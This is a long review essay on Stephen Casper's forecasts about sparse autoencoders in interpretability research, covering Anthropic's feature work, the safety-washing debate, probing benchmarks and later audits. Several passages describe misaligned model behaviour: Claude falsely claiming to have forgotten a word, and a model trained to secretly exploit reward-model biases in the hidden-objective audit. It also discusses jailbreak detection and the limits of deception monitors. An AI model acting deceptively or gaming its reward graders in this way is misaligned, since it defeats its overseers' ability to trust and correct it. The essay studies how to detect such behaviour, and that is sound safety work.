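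The researchers also found features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. In one case study, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have forgotten it, which a model of this kind can't do. When they increased the activation of a feature for inner conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

Despite these results, Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They could measure the loss precisely but did not know whether a low loss meant they had found what they wanted. Their dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a feature in the largest SAE. Concepts that were rarer in the training text needed larger dictionaries, and one that occurred once in a billion tokens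 would need roughly a billion live features. They estimated that finding all the features with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had taken. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since the behaviour that testers miss is likely to be rare.

### The ten forecasts

| | Forecast | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People inspect what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
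| 2 | Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard cheap methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Running the model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data never called on | 20% | No |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
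| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Spotting abnormal inputs by how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | No |
| 9 | Latent adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen to suit known features | 5% | No |

Casper distinguished the first three forecasts from the rest. In the thread that Mowshowitz (2024) reproduces in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, he wrote that interpretability researchers had done all three things before and that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques.

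Most of the other forecasts were about tasks where an SAE would have to compete with another method. It would have to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) better than an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty, and remove a harmful behaviour in a way that was competitive with screening the data. The tasks involving new faults and arbitrary edits were difficult because researchers could not choose a problem to suit the features they already had. Casper would have been really impressed if an SAE had exposed a model trained to misbehave on cue, provided the SAE's training data contained no examples of the misbehaviour.

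### What the score means

In *EIS XIII* (2024), which he labelled part 13 of 12, Casper scored the paper against his expectations. Anything he had given probability p earned 1 − p points if the paper did it and lost p points if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that his forecasts had been accurate but that the paper had "underperformed". On social media he said he had gone "10 for 10", because every outcome he had thought more likely than not had happened and none of the others had.

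Some arithmetic that is not Casper's suggests that the score is weak evidence about the paper. If the ten events were independent, his probabilities imply a 33 per cent chance that none of the last seven would happen (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95). The score's standard deviation would be about 1.02, so −0.74 is well within the normal range. The actual combination of outcomes would also be the most likely one, with a probability of about 25 per cent. The events probably weren't independent, because a team that set out to beat one baseline would be more likely to try another. That makes it even less surprising that none of the last seven happened.

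Casper's forecasts scored well by the same calculation. Their mean squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50 per cent to every question, although the first two questions were very easy.

The sign of the score also depends on one debatable verdict. Casper counted the safety-relevant features towards the third forecast but not the sixth, which he later described as *competitively* finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He had originally given a 25 per cent chance to finding and fixing one, then added that this would have to be competitive to be useful. A generous judge might say that Templeton and colleagues found and fixed a dishonest answer when they made Claude admit it could not forget, which would raise the score to +0.26. Casper's stricter reading is reasonable, since they had corrected the answer to only one prompt, but a score whose sign depends on a single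 verdict can't support much of a conclusion.

A low score could also mean that Anthropic had tried other things. For example, Casper didn't think anyone there was working on latent adversarial training with SAEs, and its absence from the paper isn't evidence that it would have failed.

### The charge of safety washing

Casper called the paper's experiments brilliant. But he was beginning to worry that Anthropic's recent interpretability research was "better explained by safety washing than practical safety work", meaning that the company was presenting it as a contribution to safety to gain credit the results did not justify. He objected to both the experiments and the way Anthropic publicised them.

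He thought the paper relied on cherry-picked examples, as he had said of earlier circuits work. One of the paper's authors assured Mowshowitz that it did not, and Anthropic had published 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary. Together with the comparison with neurons, these are good evidence against the suspicion that most features are unreadable. They are weaker evidence against cherry-picking in the steering results, because the researchers had searched for the features used in the striking demonstrations.

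Casper also complained that Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other methods, though the paper did include one small comparison. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues took the handful of examples they had used to find a feature and built a direction from them simply by subtracting the model's activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They did not claim that this settled the matter, since they had tested the method with very few examples. Another commenter pointed out that they hadn't used benchmarks either. They could have checked, for instance, whether turning down the flattery features improved Claude's score on a standard test of flattery.

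One reader asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had looked where results were easiest to find. He wanted them to start with a predetermined list of edits, such as one from the model-editing literature, and then try to make those edits with SAEs. He also wanted a comparison with fine-tuning and the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He conceded that this comparison would be awkward, because an SAE takes a lot of compute to train and relatively little to use afterwards, but said that a baseline was still necessary.

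Casper has the stronger argument about control. But SAEs might be valuable for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes with approval, argued that SAEs can do this, whereas people who build a steering direction from examples impose their own concepts on the model. The natural test is whether an SAE leads someone to a fault they didn't know about, which was the subject of Casper's seventh forecast.

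Other commenters thought Casper was undervaluing the work of testing SAEs at scale. One wrote that outsiders could run many of the experiments he wanted but could not train SAEs on a model like Sonnet. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have done the scaling work first, but it doesn't excuse the missing baselines, because only Anthropic could have run those on Sonnet.

Casper criticized sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which Templeton and colleagues list among their key results. He thought such claims suggested far more than the experiments had shown. He added that the paper ignored earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which the examples that most activate a neuron suggest a simple meaning that does not hold up on other data. He wrote that peer review would normally catch such problems, but that Anthropic did not take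 part in it.

Two months later, Anthropic's own researchers gave him some support. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested whether the features highlighted in the paper fired whenever their concept was present. The original tests had mostly checked the reverse, whether the concept was present whenever the feature fired. The researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept, and found too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to use. The other three features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, mostly did not fire on highly relevant snippets, such as a description of Angkor Wat for the tourist feature. Other features fired on some of these snippets, but the researchers could not account for all the misses. A monitor that relied on a single "deception" feature might therefore miss a lot of deception.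 However, Anthropic ran this test and published the result itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the team cared mainly about publicity.

Anthropic sought publicity for its work. Casper noted that enthusiastic posts accompanied each paper and that a *New York Times* article came out the same day as the May 2024 paper, though he granted that the article discussed limitations helpfully. He blamed the publicity for two misunderstandings. After Anthropic's previous SAE paper, in October 2023, a widely shared post declared mechanistic interpretability solved and safe superintelligence certain. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

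A commenter replied that the second error was the firm's own fault, since Anthropic's researchers had always said that interpretability was far from solved. Nanda agreed and accused the firm of lying to governments. The claim had also appeared in a letter to President Biden, and John Carmack and Martin Casado, who were associated with the letter, later admitted that the claim was false. Casper called the reply "basically fair" but still thought that researchers who make sweeping claims should expect others to misuse them and should write more defensively. That is sensible advice, but the memo is poor evidence against the May paper because the firm wrote it before the paper existed.

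Greenblatt took a position between the two sides. He thought the work was useful, but that people consistently overrated this team's papers and the team could do more to prevent this. He found the overrating particularly worrying in a field that is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Some of Anthropic's researchers hoped to check a model for deception by going through all its features. Greenblatt thought this would need much more precise results and probably much better core technology, and he would have preferred simple tools that worked.

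Greenblatt's criticism is better supported than Casper's because it doesn't depend on the researchers' motives. Casper's evidence shows that Anthropic promoted results whose practical value it had not yet demonstrated. But he offered no evidence of whether the team was seeking credit or sincerely believed that basic understanding would eventually make models safer. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had presented its work in the best light, but he was confident that the safety motive was real.

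Anthropic's researchers later tested steering more systematically and reported mixed results on social bias. Features that seemed to concern gender bias also affected age bias, but a "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without much damage to the abilities they tested.

### Eight out of ten within a year

Mowshowitz thought it was unreasonable for Casper to judge the paper by whether its technique beat the alternatives, since Anthropic was trying to find out whether the technique worked at all and what it could do. Mowshowitz expected most of the achievements missing from the paper to arrive within a year.

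*Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, tested a similar expectation. The question was whether there would be public evidence by 26 May 2025 that researchers had achieved at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. At one point bettors put the chance at 16 per cent. After the deadline, the question's creator presumed that this had not happened, invited objections, and resolved the question as "no" on 2 June.

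Only 18 people had traded, and the creator did not publish a verdict on each item. Reaching eight would have required five of the seven items that Casper said were missing, so as many as four of them could still have been achieved. The result is evidence against Mowshowitz's optimism but does not quite refute it, because four of seven is still most of them.

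## The October 2024 forecasts and how they turned out

Casper was more hopeful by the autumn. In his fourteenth post, published on 11 October 2024, he asked whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become practically useful. Nanda had put a related question on a forecasting site, asking whether anyone would, within a year, use SAEs or a similar technique on a practical task and beat the baselines. Forecasters gave this a 63 per cent chance. Casper thought that was surprisingly low and told his readers to bet on yes.

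### Five tiers of rigour

He now sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers:

1. Pontification: researchers declare that they have interpreted a model, without testing the claim.
2. Basic science: they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Toy or streetlight demonstrations: they accomplish a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or a case chosen to suit the method.
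4. Useful engineering: they show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques, or does something those techniques can't.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool is competitive and also does more to reduce risk than to advance what AI can do.

The fifth tier was a new and stricter test, which Casper thought no research had yet met. In his 2023 posts, he had asked only whether a tool worked as well as its rivals.

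Casper put 2024 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues high in the third tier. They had removed a gender bias from a small model that predicted people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, gender was enough to predict the profession. The usual remedy is to collect examples that break this link, such as biographies of male nurses, but Marks and colleagues didn't use any. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the SAE features behind the classifier's answers and deletes those they judge irrelevant to the task, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues explain in their work on automating it. Casper thought the set-up resembled real debugging, where nobody may know in advance what to look for. But he still called the task a toy because the bias was already known and the model was small.

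That result looks less impressive now. Marks acknowledged in 2025 that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had expected. He maintained that the principle still holds, because deleting words can't remove every misleading cue.

Only one study reached the fourth tier, and Casper said it barely did. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Casper thought this might have been hard to achieve in any other way. He cited no comparison with the obvious alternative of having the players study AlphaZero's games for the same amount of time, so the placement rests on his judgement.

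### Eight new forecasts

Casper then made eight forecasts about the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He gave the same probabilities for all three because he didn't know enough about their work to tell them apart.

| Forecast | Methods it must compete with | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in the SAE's training data | Fine-tuning and machine unlearning | 60% |
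| Find new inputs that exploit the model | Standard adversarial attacks | 20% |
| Detect abnormal inputs by how the SAE responds to them | Statistical anomaly detection | 20% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was convincingly absent from that data | Fine-tuning and machine unlearning | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through sparse changes to SAE features | Other cheap fine-tuning methods | 15% |
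| Make arbitrary edits to the model | Fine-tuning and model editing | 15% |
| Attack the model, or train it against attacks, by perturbing SAE features | Other methods that perturb activations | 10% |
| Prevent harmful behaviours that were absent from the SAE's training data | Compressing the model | 10% |

He said his probabilities would have been much higher without the comparisons. He also thought every item was possible, except perhaps the arbitrary edits.

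Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the phrase "next paper". He said that if his team got good results on one item, it would probably publish them without waiting for more, and that it might also publish a scientific study of SAEs or negative results. What counted as the next paper would therefore depend on how the team divided up its work, so Shah recommended forecasts with dates. He also thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100 per cent, whereas Casper's came to 165. Casper replied that expecting 1.65 achievements from a paper didn't seem crazy to him, but he conceded that Shah had a point and promised not to complain if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

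Shah was right about the criterion. Asking whether anyone had done these things by late 2026 is fairer and more generous to SAEs.

### SAEs against simple probes

Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind looked for practical uses for SAEs and published mostly negative results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious safety work, they should already make some ordinary task easier. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks.

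The standard tool for this is a linear probe. It takes the model's activations, x, and flags a request if

w · x + c > 0,

where labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant c. The researchers compared this with probes that used the SAE's feature activities, fᵢ, in place of x, and allowed only a few of them to have any weight. They expected the ordinary probe to win on familiar data. But with thousands of weights it might also latch on to accidental cues, so they hoped that a probe built from one or a few meaningful features would hold up better on unfamiliar data.

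They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as requests to put a nasty sentence into capitals.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar data, and the best single SAE feature did worse. The researchers wondered whether the SAE had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained it further on the model's chats. This helped, but the ordinary probe still did better. Probes using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the ordinary probe did, the reverse of what the team had hoped.

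SAEs did help in one way, by quickly revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison. This arguably helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on formatting. The researchers thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

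Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic after an initial two-week sprint, when they wrote a post whose title answered the question of what SAE probing was good for with "Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and reported that their results had become "substantially more negative". Ordinary probes had matched SAEs even on the case studies that first excited them, including finding misleading cues and poor-quality data. SAEs had also seemed to gain from combining information across many words, but a better ordinary probe removed most of that advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes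 most earlier studies for measuring SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction error, and notes that few had compared them rigorously with standard methods. Casper had made much the same complaint about interpretability in 2023.

SAEs did no better at steering. One benchmark on two Gemma models drew its target concepts from lists of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. They still performed worse than a direction computed as the difference between average activations, the kind of baseline that had mostly failed in Anthropic's small comparison in 2024. Prompting and fine-tuning worked better still. Other researchers built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs could reconstruct the data without recovering those features.

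Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and they made the technique a lower priority. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda himself, who had mentored many of the young researchers who took up SAEs.

### Was probing a fair test?

Marks thought the Google DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which may be false. He would have preferred a test in which people used their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier could rely on, as in SHIFT.

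Another commenter pointed out that an SAE loses some of the information in x, so a probe built on its features starts at a disadvantage. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from the researchers' definition, so an SAE could capture that concept perfectly and still score badly. The commenter suggested predicting what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

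These objections weaken the inference that SAEs fail to find the model's own concepts, but for an engineer who needs to catch harmful requests, the ordinary probe still works better and takes much less compute. Nanda also replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several other attempts had failed, SAEs had many technical faults, and the successes seemed niche or contrived. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses should not be so hard to find.

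### The hidden-objective audit

SAEs looked better in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published on 13 March 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to investigate the model. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for real audits and a way to develop techniques for them.

The secret aim was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used to train chatbots. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 fictional biases in these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

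Three of the four teams discovered the aim. Two of them had SAEs and quickly found features related to the graders' biases. The third used the training data without SAEs. Marks later said that searching the data by meaning was a good baseline. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs can lead people to a problem that nobody has described to them, which steering Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge did not show. However, an auditor who has the training data may not need SAEs.

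Four days after Anthropic's announcement, Casper published a fifteenth post in the series, entitled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*.

Later work strengthened the case for interpretability in audits, though not for SAEs in particular. Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. AI agents that used them were better than baseline agents at finding the root cause of the same kind of planted misalignment, and could do so without access to the training data that caused the misalignment. Other researchers compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning. An agent that saw the differences was much better at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the model.

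The second of these studies also shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces that they appear in the first few words of unrelated text, so a planted objective may be much easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training. Four human teams are also too few to measure how much a particular tool contributes. A newer benchmark makes that measurement possible by giving an AI investigator different sets of tools and running it on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

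Anthropic now also uses interpretability in reports on its models, including the 2026 system card (a public safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that the company finds the techniques informative, but weaker evidence that they work better than other ways of learning the same things.

### Where the eight forecasts stand

None of the eight forecasts has clearly come true. The closest is the one Casper thought most likely, which was finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data. Teams in the audit identified the model's aim, but removing it was not part of their task. Attempts to make language models forget dangerous knowledge by suppressing SAE features worked less well than existing methods, though Smith and colleagues did see "signs of life" in unlearning for image generators.

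The steering results count against the forecasts about arbitrary edits and fine-tuning through SAE features. If SAEs do worse than other methods even on concepts taken from their own dictionaries, they are unlikely to do better on edits that someone else has chosen. The evidence on abnormal inputs is less direct, because the probes that beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests were trained on labelled examples, which an anomaly detector doesn't have. SAEs might still be competitive at anomaly detection, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this convincingly.

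The forecast about new attacks had some groundwork behind it, since Casper mentioned that Smith and Brinkmann had already used SAEs to find simple weaknesses in reward models, but their work did not compete with standard attacks. Perturbing SAE features in latent adversarial training also seems to remain unproven. The closest work Casper cited, by Yu and colleagues, trained models against changes to a direction that controls refusal, and it did not outperform ordinary latent adversarial training. The two forecasts about behaviours absent from the SAE's training data appear unmet as well. They were among the hardest, because an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature that its data never activates.

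If all eight forecasts count as failures, the score under Casper's earlier rule is −1.65. If the events were independent, his probabilities implied about a 13 per cent chance that all eight would fail. Counting the audit as fulfilling the first forecast would raise the score to −0.65. Either way, he was somewhat too optimistic about SAEs, even though he was one of the field's best-known critics and the labs had two years, rather than a single paper, to fulfil his forecasts.

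### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers now disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Nanda's team took a pragmatic view, in which researchers pick a task that matters, compare their method with strong baselines and keep whatever works. Smith and colleagues doubted that a model contains one true set of concepts for an SAE to discover. They thought an approximate understanding might be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect deception, and planned to study fine-tuned models, deliberately deceptive models and models that reason at length before they answer. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained failures.

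Others have also found exploratory uses for SAEs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes running a collection of texts through a language model and using the SAE features as labels. This is meant to make searching and comparing large datasets cheaper than asking a language model about every text, and to give more control than standard numerical summaries do.

Marks had also treated SAEs as rough tools. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. But he conceded that many people had hoped to make a model safe by listing everything it represents, and that they needed to revise their views substantially.

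He disagreed with Nanda's team about which tasks to choose. Suppose one model tells people what it believes and another tells them what they want to hear. If the people know the right answers, both models may give the same replies, so their outputs can't show which is which. Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in cases like this, where suitable data is hard to collect, and only about 35 per cent in discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* similarly argues that standard machine learning can already enforce properties that show up in a model's inputs and outputs, so interpretability should tackle the ones that don't. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could put the same effort into creating better data. This objection is reasonable and will be hard to answer without an example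 from a model that nobody has deliberately altered.

The more ambitious camp, which includes Leo Gao of OpenAI, still wants to understand networks fully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a tool can be useful without providing understanding. For example, when one model explains another's activations in words, the explanation may include thoughts about being tested that are not in the activations. This is a real danger, but a good way to detect such errors is to compare the explanation with what the explained model does in new situations. Casper asked for something close to this in 2023.

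Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, allow for both aims in their paper on open problems. They point out that an AI system that outperforms every tool people have designed must represent something people don't yet know. Studying a model that predicts protein structures might therefore teach biologists about protein folding. The AlphaZero study had already done something like this for chess.

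### If the tools work

Casper ended his fourteenth post by wondering whether he had worried too much about interpretability failing and too little about what would happen if it succeeded. He wrote that unless the tools made AI safer on balance, the work on them would have been a waste for safety. He expected the tools to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should generally be easier than adding one. But companies could also use them to build more capable systems, and he had little confidence that companies would use them only for good. Safety washing and corporate secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether they did.

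A commenter replied that AI would become very capable anyway, so what mattered was whether the first superintelligent system was aligned, and that would be much harder to ensure without knowing how it worked internally. This is a good reason to want interpretability tools, but it doesn't answer Casper's concern about who controls them. Less than a week after his fifteenth post, he published an essay outside the series, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*.
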